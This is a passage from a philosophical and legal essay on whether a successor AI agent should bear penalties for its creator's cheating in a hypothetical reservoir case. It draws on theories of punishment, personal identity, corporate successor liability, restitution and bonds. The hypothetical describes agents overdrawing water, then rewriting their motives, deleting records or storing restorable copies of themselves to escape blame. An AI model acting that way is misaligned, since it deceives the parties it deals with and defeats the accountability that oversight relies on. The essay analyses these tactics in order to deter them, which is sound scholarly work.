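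A duty of rescue would not justify taking 300 from the successor, because nobody has to give up 300 to discourage strangers from taking 50 units too many. If overdrawing were about to leave a town without water, and taking 5 from the successor would prevent that, the successor would have a duty to give up the 5. But anyone else whose 5 would have the same effect would have that duty too, so it would not depend on what the creator did.

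Tomlin also objects to how Tadros's theory describes such cases. He compares Ruth with Sarah, a murderer, and supposes that each serves the same short sentence to avert the same threat. On Tadros's theory the two punishments are morally equivalent, since both are harmful and each woman has a duty to bear hers. Tomlin finds this hard to accept and prefers to say that Sarah has forfeited her right not to be punished, while Ruth still has hers and the government infringes it. If he is right, a neighbour that charged the successor in an emergency would probably owe it something afterwards, perhaps an apology or the money back.

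### Rawls on punishing the innocent when it is useful

Someone who cares only about consequences may be unmoved by any of this. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, argues that even a utilitarian, who judges institutions by how much good they do, has reason to reject punishing innocent people. He is answering the philosopher E. F. Carritt, who claimed that utilitarians must sometimes approve of hanging an innocent man. In Carritt's example, a cruel crime has become common and nobody can catch the criminals, but the hanging might deter them if everyone believed the man was guilty.

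Rawls replies that Carritt has not said who would make this decision or under what authority. A judge decides whether a particular person broke the law, while a legislator decides which laws would be good for society. A utilitarian should therefore ask whether it would be good to have an institution that let officials do what Carritt describes.

He calls such an institution "telishment". Senior judges, acting with the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature, may arrange the trial and conviction of an innocent person whenever they think it would be best for society, but only during a wave of similar crimes. Rawls asks who would check these officials, and how anyone could tell whether they had exceeded their powers when the scheme depends on deception. Citizens would not know whether a convict had been punished or telished, or whether to feel sorry for him,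 and they would wonder whether they might be next. Rawls concludes that the institution would almost certainly do more harm than good.

Most of these dangers come from secrecy and official discretion, and successor liability needs little of either. A published rule could make every successor liable for its creator's penalties. This would require no sham trial, because everyone would know the successor had done nothing. Officials would only have to decide who had succeeded whom.

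But that decision could bring back some of the dangers. If officials can call an agent a successor whenever it suits them, just because it bought one of the creator's pumps or copied a tenth of its code, honest agents will be afraid to take over a business from anybody. The rule would have to define a successor narrowly enough for agents to know in advance whether they were one.

Rawls also compares punishment to a price system, which works because people know the prices in advance. He thinks punishing the innocent would be about as useful as a shop whose prices changed at random and whose customers learned the price only after agreeing to buy. Under successor liability, however, the creator can know the penalty before acting, although another agent bears it. Rawls's argument is therefore strong against telishment but fairly weak against an open rule about successors, at least where creators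 care what happens to their successors.

A rule that covers all successors has another drawback. Tomlin calls it "indifference punishment" to punish a suspect without caring enough whether they are guilty, and he agrees with the philosopher Saul Smilansky that this is as troubling as telishment. The neighbour does something similar if it charges whoever is at the pumps in April without asking whether that is a new agent or the old one under a new name. Yet this version of the rule best deters creators from pretending to be their own successors, for the reason Hart gave against Bentham.

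### Successors that know the rule from the start

One reply to these objections is that the successor has no reason to be surprised. If the rule is public, every successor starts out owing whatever its creator owed. It never held the 300 free of that debt, so the neighbour is not taking anything the successor had relied on. The creator also knew the rule, and chose to build a successor in that position.

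This makes the charge less harsh. An agent that knows on its first day that it may owe 300 can put money aside, while an unexpected penalty in its second year might ruin it. In Hart's terms, the rule restores some of the successor's power to predict what will happen to it.

But Hart treated prediction and choice as separate advantages, and the rule lets the successor predict the penalty without giving it a choice that could avoid it. If a government announced a fine for everyone born on a Tuesday, those people could plan for it, but the fine would still be unfair. Hart's principle protects whoever bears the penalty, so the creator's fair opportunity to avoid it doesn't justify punishing the successor. Otherwise, fining a criminal's children would be justified as long as the criminal had fair warning.

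The reply is more persuasive if the successor can refuse. Suppose it can either take over the pumps and the account with the debt attached, or leave them and owe nothing. If leaving them is a real option, a successor that accepts has little to complain about. But a successor that would have to shut down without the pumps has hardly been given a choice. Even when the choice is real, the successor pays because it agreed to take on the debt, not because it is guilty.

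### Would the successor exist without the scheme?

A bolder reply is that the charge does not harm the successor, because the creator would not have built it except to escape the 300. If its existence is worth having even with the debt, the successor is no worse off than if the creator had stayed honest.

The reply draws on the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit and others made well known in the early 1980s. Suppose a couple conceive a child now, knowing that it will have a painful illness, although any child they conceived a few months later would be healthy. The later child would be a different child, so the one with the illness cannot say that waiting would have been better for it. If the couple had waited, it would never have been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents the problem as a conflict between three beliefs: that an act is wrong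 only if it is bad for someone, that giving someone a flawed life worth living is not bad for them if they could have had no other, and that acts like the couple's are wrong.

In the reservoir case, the reply relies on the wrong comparison. The successor already exists in April and will go on existing whether or not the neighbour collects, but it will have 300 less if the neighbour does. Even if the non-identity problem shows that the creator didn't harm the successor by building it, the neighbour may still harm it by charging it.

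The defender's claim is also doubtful if it means that the successor has no complaint about the rule itself, as opposed to being made to pay under it. On the earlier figures, the rule deters creators that care enough about their successors, while the rest cheat and build one whatever the rule is. So the successors that pay would have existed without the rule, and would then have owed nothing.

There is an exception, because the rule may affect what kind of successor a creator builds. Without an exemption for sincere successors, a creator has less reason to build an honest one and may build a more loyal one. The loyal successor cannot say the exemption would have made it better off, because with the exemption the creator would have built another agent in its place. It can still complain about the neighbour's decision in April.

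Critics of the non-identity reply also deny that an agent must be worse off to have been wronged. If a thief steals someone's ferry ticket and the ferry sinks, the theft has saved the victim's life but still wronged them. Parfit argued that people in non-identity cases would consent to the acts that led to their existence, and so would give up any complaint. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) answer that such consent shows only that these people are better off existing, even if someone has wronged them. The successor may be glad that its creator built it and still object to being punished for what its creator did in January.

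Some philosophers believe that children have a right to be born into minimally decent conditions, and that parents can violate this right even when the child's life is worth living. A similar right would help a successor whose debts left it unable to run its pumps. It would not obviously help a successor that could pay the 300 and keep operating. That successor would have to rely on the fairness and means objections instead.

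### Which theories forbid it outright

Someone can believe in desert without accepting an absolute ban on undeserved punishment. Tomlin observes that a retributivist who thinks undeserved suffering is bad may also think that preventing a disaster is worth some of it. The ban requires the further claim that desert sets a limit which no benefit can override. Tadros reads his critic Eric Blumenson as holding a principle of this kind, which allows us to use a person as a means only if they deserve it.

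| Theory | May the neighbour punish an innocent successor to deter others? |
|---|---|
| Desert as an absolute limit | Never |
| Desert as one value among others | Only if the benefit outweighs the undeserved suffering |
| Hart's fair opportunity | Only in extreme cases, and at a cost in fairness |
| Tadros's duty view | Only if the successor has a duty of rescue to bear that much |
| Tomlin's forfeited and infringed rights | Only in extreme cases, and the successor's right remains |
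| Rawls's utilitarian test of institutions | Only if a public rule allowing it would do more good than harm |
| Utilitarianism applied case by case | Whenever this does more good than harm |

Anyone who accepts the absolute ban must apply it even when the charge is only 5 and the town is about to run dry. Most of the other theories would allow the charge in that case, but not the charge of 300 at the reservoir, which is meant to stop other agents from taking an extra 50 units a month. The utilitarian theories might also allow the 300 if the successor cannot easily escape the rule and no cheaper deterrent would work. Anyone who thinks desert is one value among others would have to decide how much an undeserved loss of 300 matters compared with the cheating it prevents.

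## The view that liability should follow the inherited fault

A rule could also hold a successor liable only if it has kept whatever made its creator do wrong. In the reservoir example, a successor that meant to go back to 150 units in April would owe the 300, while one that sincerely keeps agreements would owe nothing. This view grows out of an older question about whether a human can stop being to blame for something they did long ago.

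### Memory, character and desert

The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1694 that a person is responsible for a past action only if their consciousness extends back to it. He wrote that punishing the waking Socrates for what the sleeping Socrates thought, if the waking Socrates knew nothing of it, would be like punishing someone for what his twin did. Readers usually take him to mean that responsibility depends on memory, though scholars dispute this.

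An agent that can edit itself could easily exploit a test that bases responsibility on memory. The creator at the reservoir could delete its records of January and February and go on cheating in April, and under this test it would not be responsible for the earlier months. Yet a successor that remembered the cheating and was appalled by it would be responsible. Locke saw part of this problem: he thought courts were right to punish a man for what he did while drunk, even though he may truly have no consciousness of it, because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretence.

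In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described our earlier and later selves as connected by intentions, beliefs, desires and character traits as well as memories. These connections can weaken with time. He thought we could defend the claim that a criminal deserves less punishment as they weaken, and none if they become very weak. In his example, a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit suggests that the man may no longer deserve punishment.

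### Whether blame can run out

Khoury and Matheson develop this idea in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* They grant that it will always be true that a wrongdoer was to blame at the time of the act, but argue that the wrongdoer may no longer be to blame, just as someone who was once a fast swimmer may not be one today.

Proponents of this view reject the belief that people stay fully to blame for as long as they remain the same person. Remaining the same person takes less than it seems to. One leading account requires only that the same living body survive. The other requires the mind to be continuous, so that today's mind is strongly connected to yesterday's, yesterday's to the day before's, and so on. An adult is continuous in this way with the two-year-old they once were, even if the two share hardly any memories or aims. On both accounts, someone can therefore lose every feature that led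 them to do wrong and still be the same person.

Khoury and Matheson imagine a man called Leon, who drinks from a well that lets people live for more than 500 years. At 30 he is a ruthless conquistador and massacres an island's inhabitants. His character then changes gradually, as anyone's does, and by 530 he has the mind of a saint. He doesn't remember the massacre or have any of the beliefs or desires that led to it. Khoury and Matheson conclude that he is no longer to blame, because they hold that blame attributes a flaw to someone and Leon at 530 does not have one. In less extreme cases, they think blame fades as the relevant psychological connections to the earlier self fade. They leave open how quickly this happens and which connections count, although Khoury has suggested elsewhere that the ones that matter are those involved in carrying out the act.

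Treating blame as a matter of degree keeps any single edit from mattering too much when an agent rewrites itself piece by piece. If responsibility depended only on whether it was still the same agent, changing one line of code would at some point reduce what it owed from 300 to nothing.

The best objection is that blame may be about what someone did, whatever they are like now. A survivor of the massacre who had also drunk from the well might know all about Leon's change and still hold the killings against him. Khoury and Matheson consider a similar reply, on which Leon remains blameworthy but other considerations make it wrong to blame him. They answer that he has no flaw that blame could attribute to him. That answer works only if blame requires a present flaw, which the survivor would deny. They allow that Leon may owe his victims compensation if he benefited from the massacre, and that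 victims who don't know how far he has changed may reasonably blame him.

Leon is also an extreme case. Khoury and Matheson can still accept Kaiserman's point that courts rightly punish a repentant burglar, as long as the burglar's mind has otherwise hardly changed. A creator that alters only its willingness to cheat, and keeps its memories, skills and purposes, has changed far less than Leon. If every psychological connection counts, the creator is still largely to blame. It escapes blame only if blame depends entirely on the trait that caused the wrong, as in Diamantis's theory of companies.

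### A guilty program in a new body

For software, tests based on identity give odd answers even when the program has not changed. Conscious Entities describes a hypothetical robot, Crimbot 1, that has done something bad. Engineers switch it off, copy its program into a new body of the same design and wipe the memory in the old one. The old body now runs Saintbot, a program that never did anything wrong, so punishing that body seems absurd. But the program in the new body is only a copy, and the engineers could make as many more as they liked. If guilt requires the original program in its original body, wiping the old body destroyed the culprit, and the copy is innocent.

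The blog then shrinks the interruption. Every second, Crimbot 2 saves its program to internal storage and immediately loads it again. Crimbot 3 merely pauses for the same length of time. The two robots behave identically and for identical reasons, so it is hard to see how one could be guilty and the other innocent. Each possible rule treats the robots differently:

| Robot | If guilt stays with the body | If guilt stays with the original copy of the program | If guilt follows the fault |
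|---|---|---|---|
| Old body, now running Saintbot | Guilty | Innocent | Innocent |
| New body, running a copy of Crimbot 1 | Innocent | Innocent | Guilty |
| Crimbot 2, which reloads itself every second | Guilty | Innocent | Guilty |
| Crimbot 3, which only pauses | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The blog concludes that such robots have no personal identity and therefore cannot be moral agents. The last column suggests a less drastic answer, since its verdict in every row is the one most people would expect. Moving, copying or reloading a program does not remove its fault, so doing so would not let it escape liability.

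This view leaves open how much each copy should pay. If the creator at the reservoir left ten copies of itself, all ten would have the fault. Charging each of them 300 would raise 3,000 for a wrong that brought in 100, while charging each of them 30 would raise the original 300. A commenter on the blog suggests punishing copies only if the robot cares what happens to them when it plans its actions, but that addresses only whether the threat would work.

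### Diamantis's test for companies

American criminal law generally holds a successor company liable for its predecessor's crimes, however much the company has changed. In *Successor Identity*, Diamantis proposes holding a successor liable only if it shares the predecessor's "criminal identity", meaning the features of the organisation that encouraged, enabled or tolerated the crime, or failed to prevent or detect it. A court would first identify those features, then decide whether the successor had inherited them.

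He illustrates this with a bank called Fells Wargo, loosely based on Wells Fargo, which has opened large numbers of accounts without its customers' permission. It sells its wealth-management division to another bank, renames itself "Fells Wargo Re-Established" and forces out its chief executive. Investigators find that the cause was a high-pressure sales culture in the retail division, where staff had to open eight accounts for every customer or lose their jobs. The new name does not change that culture, and losing one executive rarely does in a large organisation, so the renamed bank remains liable. The bank that bought the wealth-management division is not liable, provided the culture never spread to that division.

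Diamantis looks for the fault in a company's culture and its compliance programme, the procedures for preventing and detecting lawbreaking. He doubts that the fault will usually lie in particular employees or shareholders. New employees adapt to the rules and culture they find, so replacing people often changes little, and most shareholders have no part in running a large company. More than one successor can inherit the fault. But Diamantis requires an unbroken causal history, so a company that developed the same bad culture independently would not be liable.

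Diamantis supports the theory with research on how people judge identity. People tend to think something has become a different thing when it loses a deep trait that governs its behaviour, especially a good or bad one. In one experiment, participants who read about a school in Nazi Germany were more likely to say it had become a different school if it replaced Nazi ideology with ordinary subjects than if only its administrators changed. He infers that a company that loses the trait that caused its crime will also seem to be a different company.

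This support is fairly thin, because the participants were judging schools, and someone can think that a school has become a different one and still hold it responsible for its past. Diamantis also accepts that a reformed company may still be the same company under contract law. His theory is easier to defend as a rule about who should bear a penalty than as a claim about what a company is.

This view is harder to apply to a newly built agent. If a thief brought up a child to steal, the child would inherit the thief's fault through an unbroken causal history, but nobody would punish the child for what the thief stole before the child was born. Diamantis agrees that we should not punish children for their parents' crimes. He thinks human identity rests largely on the body, and he uses the fault to identify companies because they have nothing comparable. If a newly built agent is more like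 a child than a reorganised company, its inherited fault is a reason to watch it closely and to punish it for what it does itself, but not to punish it for what its predecessor did in January. Khoury and Matheson don't settle this, because they argue only that blame can lapse while a person remains the same, and set aside whether it can pass to someone else.

### Reform, deterrence and desert

Diamantis argues that his rule would serve the main purposes of criminal law better than automatic liability does. His best argument concerns rehabilitation. Under present law, a company that investigates itself is more likely to be found out, and repairing the fault doesn't cancel its liability. Suppose the fine for an old crime is 300, and an internal investigation would raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%. The expected fine rises from 30 to 150, so the company saves 120 on average by not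 investigating. Under Diamantis's rule, a company that investigated and repaired the fault would owe no fine. It would be 30 better off than if it had done nothing, before paying for the investigation and repair.

Diamantis concedes that the threat of punishment would deter companies less. But he points out that employees often commit corporate crimes for a bonus or a promotion and count on the company to cover for them. A company that could avoid a fine by reforming would have less reason to do so, and those employees would face a greater risk. Companies that failed to reform would still be fined, and reformed ones could still face civil claims and orders to repay victims.

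This argument depends on someone inside the organisation remaining after it reforms. At the reservoir, the agent that planned the cheating is the one that changed, so there is no employee left to report. Diamantis acknowledges that a company can commit a crime even when no individual within it has, and that his rule would then sometimes leave nobody to punish. He expects the overall loss of deterrence to be modest but does not measure it.

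He argues that a successor without the fault does not deserve punishment, because punishing it amounts to punishing someone else. He imagines a small company whose employee has secretly committed a crime. A larger company with excellent controls buys it without knowing about the crime and applies those controls to the whole business. Present law makes the buyer liable for something it could not have prevented and has already put right. The fine would also fall mainly on shareholders and employees, most of whom are innocent.

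### Planning the wrong and the cure together

The rule works well for companies that discover an old crime and decide to reform, but much less well for an agent that plans its reform before committing the crime. On the earlier figures, a creator that removes its fault for 10 still gains 90, the same as it would if the rule exempted all sincere successors.

Khoury and Matheson discuss a similar worry, that wrongdoers could escape blame by doing a little charity work. They answer that charity work is only evidence of change, and that blame fades only when someone's psychology changes. They don't think this is too lenient, because people cannot alter their beliefs and desires at will. A program that can edit its own code may be able to do so, and might complete in an afternoon a change that took Leon 500 years.

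Diamantis replies that a company could escape liability this way only once, because a company that has lost its fault has also lost the disposition to cheat again, and one that keeps the disposition remains liable. This limits how often a single agent can profit. But a hundred creators that each cheat once, as the one at the reservoir did, will together take 10,000 units more than they agreed to, and a single wrong may gain a creator all it wants. A creator could also store a copy of its old self and set a timer to restore it in May. The fault would then still exist, but the neighbour would have to find the stored copy to prove it.

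His other suggestion is to increase the penalty for companies caught before they reform. At the reservoir, a penalty of 900 would be enough if the authorities had a one-in-nine chance of catching the creator before it changed. A company may take months to change its culture, which gives investigators some time, but a program might change itself a second after taking the water. If the chance of catching it is only one in a thousand, the penalty has to be about 100,000, which is probably more than the creator has.

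Diamantis also considers making liability proportional to how much of the fault remains, so that a bank that had repaired two of three defects would still bear some liability. This would discourage half-finished reforms, but a creator that could remove its whole fault would still pay nothing.

His definition of the fault may be more useful than any of these replies. It includes features that enabled the crime, and the creator's power to replace itself between meter readings helped make the cheating worthwhile. An honest successor with the same power has kept part of what made the wrong possible. On a strict reading, it would remain liable until it gave up that power or made it useless, perhaps by agreeing to weekly readings. That would make it harder to escape liability completely. But many agents that have never cheated have the same power, and it seems unfair to blame a successor for January's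 cheating because of something it is merely able to do.

### The escape plan as a separate wrong

Another reply is that the creator did wrong twice, first by taking the water and then by arranging for nobody to be left to blame. The law often treats the second kind of act as a separate offence. Destroying evidence, for example, can be a crime even if nobody proves the crime it would have shown. The neighbour could then accuse the creator of planning to escape blame as well as of cheating.

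A creator that removes its willingness to cheat can also remove its willingness to plan escapes from liability, so its successor has neither fault. Courts face an easier version of this problem when someone gets drunk to have an excuse for an assault. They can refuse the excuse because the person who made the plan is still there after sobering up. Someone who thinks that an agent remains the same after rewriting its motives could refuse the successor's excuse for the same reason. But anyone who thinks that liability follows the fault cannot, because the successor doesn't have the fault.

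Diamantis compares a reformed company to a criminal who has died. Almost everyone accepts that death leaves some crimes unpunished, and that punishing someone else instead would be unjust. The comparison gives a good reason to spare the successor, but it doesn't show that sparing it would preserve deterrence. Hardly anyone would die to avoid a fine, whereas a creator that cares only about watering its valley may give up nothing it values by becoming honest after it has been paid.

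Making the plan an offence could still deter creators if others might discover the plan in time. Suppose the neighbour has a one-in-six chance of catching the creator cheating before it changes, and another one-in-six chance of catching it preparing its escape. If the penalty for each offence is 300, the creator expects to lose 100, as much as it would with a one-in-three chance of being caught cheating. But agents may replace themselves for ordinary reasons, such as fixing errors or running the pumps more cheaply. The neighbour would need evidence of what the replacement was for, and the creator could delete its notes.

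## The view that recovering gains and taking security can replace punishment

A neighbour that cannot prove why the creator replaced itself may still find out where the money went. If the 100 from the water sales is in the successor's account, the neighbour can ask for it back without accusing the successor of anything. A bond could also put some of the creator's own money at risk. The argument for successor liability assumed that nothing else could make the wrong unprofitable. People who favour these measures deny that, so they have to show that the amounts recovered and put at risk would be enough to remove the profit.

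### Taking property back from whoever holds it

Fraudulent transfer law allows creditors to undo a gift or sale that a debtor made to keep property out of their reach. They can often undo a transfer made without that intent too, if the debtor could not pay its debts and received much less than the property was worth. A creator that owes 300 and hands its pumps and account to a successor for nothing closely resembles such a debtor.

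This could recover more than the 100. If the creator left property worth 500, the neighbour could collect the full 300 from it and the successor would keep the other 200. Like an heir whose parent died in debt, the successor would inherit less but wouldn't have to pay out of its own earnings. The neighbour would have to show that the creator already owed the 300 in March, before anyone had read the meters. If the creator only rewrote its own motives, there is no transfer to undo, and the neighbour would have to argue that the debt stayed with the account.

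American securities regulators have a remedy that reaches only the proceeds of the wrong. They can name as a "relief defendant" someone they do not accuse of wrongdoing but who holds money from another person's fraud. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated the test for this remedy in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sanchez-Diaz Monge* (2023). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued Luis Jimenez Carrillo for fraud and claimed that $134,500 of the proceeds had paid for a BMW for his former wife, Yolanda Sanchez-Diaz, who had no part in the scheme. A lower court ordered her to pay $169,804, the price of the car plus interest.

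The appeals court reversed the order, holding that the SEC must show both that Sanchez-Diaz received ill-gotten funds and that she had no legitimate claim to them. A recipient has a legitimate claim if she gave something of more than nominal value in exchange, such as goods, work or the surrender of a legal right, but not if the money was a gift. Sanchez-Diaz had taken on full-time care of the couple's son, so she owed nothing. The lower court had used a stricter test from bankruptcy law, which would have required her to give roughly as much as she received.

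The successor at the reservoir gave nothing for the account, so under either test it would have to return the 100. A creator could try to give its successor a legitimate claim to the money by hiring it to run the pumps for a wage of 100. The First Circuit accepts that a worker can keep genuine wages for work actually done, but it also describes another court's conclusion that a supposed $5 million loan was not genuine, partly because the borrower denied having to repay it.

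It is less clear how much the neighbour may take if the successor has invested the 100 and now has 160. In *SEC v. Ahmed* (2023), the Second Circuit faulted a judge for not asking whether the gains on frozen assets were too remote from the fraud. It also told the judge to check, asset by asset, whether the relief defendants owned the property only in name.

The neighbour would not have to show that it lost anything. The United States Supreme Court held unanimously in June 2026 that the SEC can recover unjust profits without proving that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). By analogy, the neighbour could recover the creator's 100 even if the reservoir had been full all winter. Campbell, Nowak and Helms, in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, point out that the decision left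 the scope and constitutional status of this power unsettled.

### What an innocent holder owes

Recovery needs a moral justification too, since it leaves the successor with 100 less. Butt offers one in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, using an example. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, so the gardener instead cuts the hedge of her neighbour, who is on holiday. The neighbour had meant to order the same peacock at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. He is delighted when he comes home, and answers the door with the cash in his hand, but finds the woman there instead of the gardener.

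Butt thinks he should give her the money, though he admits that audiences divide sharply over the case. Although the man did not choose to receive the benefit, he is choosing to keep it. Butt finds it inconsistent to condemn a wrong and then refuse to help undo it, at least when helping would leave us no worse off than if the wrong had never happened. That condition also limits what the successor owes. Returning the 100 would leave the successor where it would have been without the cheating, while paying 300 would leave it 200 worse off.

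In a variation that closely resembles the reservoir case, the man's mother swaps the notes to benefit him, then disappears and leaves no assets. Butt thinks this gives him an even stronger reason to pay. Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, disagree because they do not think a wrongdoer's guilty intention can taint the person it was meant to help. But none of them would make him pay more than he gained.

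Goodin and Barry imagine someone who discovers at 50 that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. He cannot give back the education, so they think he should give up its value to him in cash. If he gained only a little while the rejected applicant's life went badly wrong, he still owes only what he gained. They suggest that public funds might cover the rest, because spreading the loss makes each person's share small. If the benefit was worth $100,000 and there was a 30% chance of a bribe, they think $30,000 would be a defensible payment.

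They allow exceptions even to this. An innocent holder may have mixed the benefit with their own work so thoroughly that they cannot return one without the other. Or the holder may have relied on a payment in a way that would leave them very badly off if they had to return it, which lawyers call a change of position. A successor that innocently spent the 100 on a pump it could not resell might have that defense.

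Some philosophers doubt that there is any such duty. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* summarises an argument by Lippert-Rasmussen that all the best explanations of it fail. He argues that if keeping a benefit undermines someone's condemnation of a wrong, then a victim who declines repayment also undermines their own condemnation. Fornaroli (2025), in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that we can defend the duty only as a matter of distributive justice, not as a way of correcting a wrong. On that view, it would presumably matter whether the successor was poorer than the neighbour.

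These doubts are more serious for inherited advantages than for money that the creator moved into an account a month ago. Butt hesitates to let courts enforce the duty on individuals, mainly because outsiders cannot tell how much someone values a peacock hedge, a difficulty that doesn't arise with 100 in an account. Goodin (2013), in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, recommends recovery partly because it requires less information than other responses to wrongdoing. The neighbour only has to trace the money, and doesn't have to decide whether the successor is sincere or how much of the creator's fault it kept.

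### Why recovery alone leaves a profit

Recovery is easier to justify than a penalty, but it deters less. Suppose the creator leaves the 100 in the account and cares about its successor as much as itself. The two agents read the meters only when the coin lands heads, so the neighbour recovers the 100 half the time. The creator pays 10 for the successor and loses 50 on average, which leaves an average gain of 40. Recovery would deter it only if the neighbour found out more than nine times in ten. If the creator spends the money in February, there is nothing left to recover, and it gains 90 whichever way the coin lands.

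Collecting more than the gain would solve this, but it would no longer be recovery. According to an article on Mondaq, an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Liu v. SEC* (2020), limits the SEC to a defendant's net profits. Someone who loses only their net profits is back where they started, so a wrong that might go undetected is still profitable on average. To deter the creator, the neighbour would have to collect more than 180 each time it found out, and only 100 of that would be the gain. If the rest came out of the successor's own earnings, the successor would be paying a penalty.

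### A bond lodged in advance

The creator could provide the 80 itself. Each agent deposits a bond with a third party before drawing any water, and the third party returns it if the quarter ends without a bad reading. If the meters show that the agent took too much, the third party keeps the bond and the neighbour recovers the gain. A bond of just over 80 is enough, because half of 180 is 90, which is what the creator would otherwise have kept.

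The bond has to be larger if the creator can spend the gain before anyone looks, or if detection is less likely:

| Chance of detection | Bond needed if the successor still holds the 100 | Bond needed if the creator has spent it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 80 | 180 |
| 25% | 260 | 360 |
| 10% | 800 | 900 |

These are break-even figures, so the bond has to be slightly larger to deter. They assume that the creator cares about its successor as much as itself. A smaller bond is enough if it cares less, because by replacing itself before the reading it gives up its own chance of getting the bond back. Suppose the creator has spent the 100, the chance of detection is 50%, and it doesn't care at all what happens to its successor. A bond of just over 90 will deter it, which is half of what the table requires, but successor liability won't. The bond won't deter it either if it was going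 to shut down in February anyway, because it wouldn't get the money back even if it behaved honestly.

Losing the bond is also less unfair to the successor than paying a fine. The creator agreed to the terms and put up its own money, and the successor took over only a chance of getting that money back. The loss cannot leave the successor in debt or reduce its later earnings. The successor could still struggle if the creator had put nearly all its money into the bond, because it would need a new bond before it could draw any water.

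Bonds also cost agents that never cheat. If an agent could otherwise earn 1% a month on its money, posting a bond of 180 for three months costs it about 5. A forfeited bond shouldn't go to the neighbour, because that would give it a reason to tamper with the meters.

### Agents with too little to lose

An agent may not have 180 to lodge as security. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way. They will therefore take too little care, and may take up activities whose risks outweigh the benefits. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars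 of damage.

A creator can deliberately make itself judgment-proof by giving its assets away before anyone reads the meters. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants whom nobody catches, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. The creator may pose both problems. A bond guarantees that there is something to take, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to read the meters, which is why the amounts in the table rise steeply.

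One remedy Shavell considers is for the government to require everyone in a risky business to own a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out those with the least reason to be careful, but also some who would do more good than harm. In his example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only $100,000 because accidents are rare. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. For this reason, Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. He also notes that owners can sometimes shield assets from liability. At the reservoir, an agent could pass an inspection in January and empty its account in February, which a bond would prevent.

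Compulsory insurance lets poorer agents take part in risky activities. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to lose only $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of about $5,000, which makes them more likely to consider whether the activity is worth it.

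Whether they also become more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can observe its customers will charge careless ones more. If it cannot, insurance may make them less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. At the reservoir, an insurer that had to pay the neighbour 300 whenever its customer overdrew would want to read the meter every week, and could catch the creator in January. If it couldn't read the meter, it would have to charge honest agents and cheats the same premium, so cheating would still be profitable even though the neighbour would get its 300.

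Advance regulation doesn't depend on anyone's assets. The agents could agree that neither may draw water without a meter that reports every day. Shavell points out that safety rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, which matters here because the neighbour would have to anticipate every way to cheat. Shavell also notes that those who follow the rules don't pay for the harm they still cause, but that hardly matters when the aim is to stop a deliberate breach.

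### Arresting the pumps

Even when there is no bond, the creator may have left something valuable behind. In maritime law, claimants can proceed against a ship when its owner is out of reach. Leibo and colleagues write that a court can order the sale of the ship and its cargo. They suggest that courts could similarly seize the operating capital of an AI agent that nobody owns, or "arrest" its software.

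In the reservoir example, the neighbour could ask a court to hold the pumps until someone paid. The court would not need to work out whether the agent running them in April was the creator, a copy or a stranger, so arresting the pumps is useful when an agent changes faster than anyone can investigate. The risk of arrest also gives anyone who takes over pumps a reason to ask for the meter readings first.

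But it matters what the neighbour collects. If it sells a pump to recover the 100, it has taken back the gain in another form. If it sells pumps worth 300, it has collected the penalty from property that the successor now depends on, and the successor may have to stop work. That is fairly easy to defend if the successor received the pumps for nothing, for the same reason that an heir inherits only what is left after the debts, but much harder if the successor bought them honestly at full price.

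Arrest works on ships because a ship is valuable and has to come into harbour. A creator that expected its pumps to be seized could rent them instead of owning them, and the neighbour would then be seizing a third party's property. Seizing a program may achieve little if other copies are running elsewhere.

### Charging whoever helps to build the successor

If a workshop builds successors for 10 each, the law could make it pay when a creator uses one to escape punishment. Unlike the successor, the workshop can refuse the job, so it has a fair opportunity to avoid the penalty, as Hart's principle requires. Shavell discusses similar rules that make general contractors, holding companies and lenders liable for harm done by the firms they deal with.

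Suppose the workshop has to pay 80 whenever the meters show that its customer cheated. It expects to pay 40 for each cheat it serves, so it would charge a known cheat 50 instead of 10. The creator would then pay 50 for its successor and expect to lose another 50 when the neighbour recovers the gain, which leaves it with nothing. This has the same effect as a bond of 80, but the creator doesn't have to lodge anything.

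The calculation assumes that the workshop can recognise a cheat. If it can't, and only one customer in ten is cheating, it will charge everyone 14. A cheat would still expect to gain 36, and the nine honest customers would each pay 4 extra. This agrees with Shavell's finding that holding third parties liable makes injurers more careful mainly when the third party can observe what the injurers do. The workshop might solve this by refusing to switch on a new agent until someone had read the old one's meter, which would burden honest customers very little.

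Other economists whom Shavell cites found that firms exposed to this kind of liability may reduce their capital to limit what they can lose. A workshop with 5 in the bank would have so little to lose that it would have little reason to ask questions. The rule also has no effect on a creator that needs no help, such as one that can rewrite its own code.

### Where security runs out

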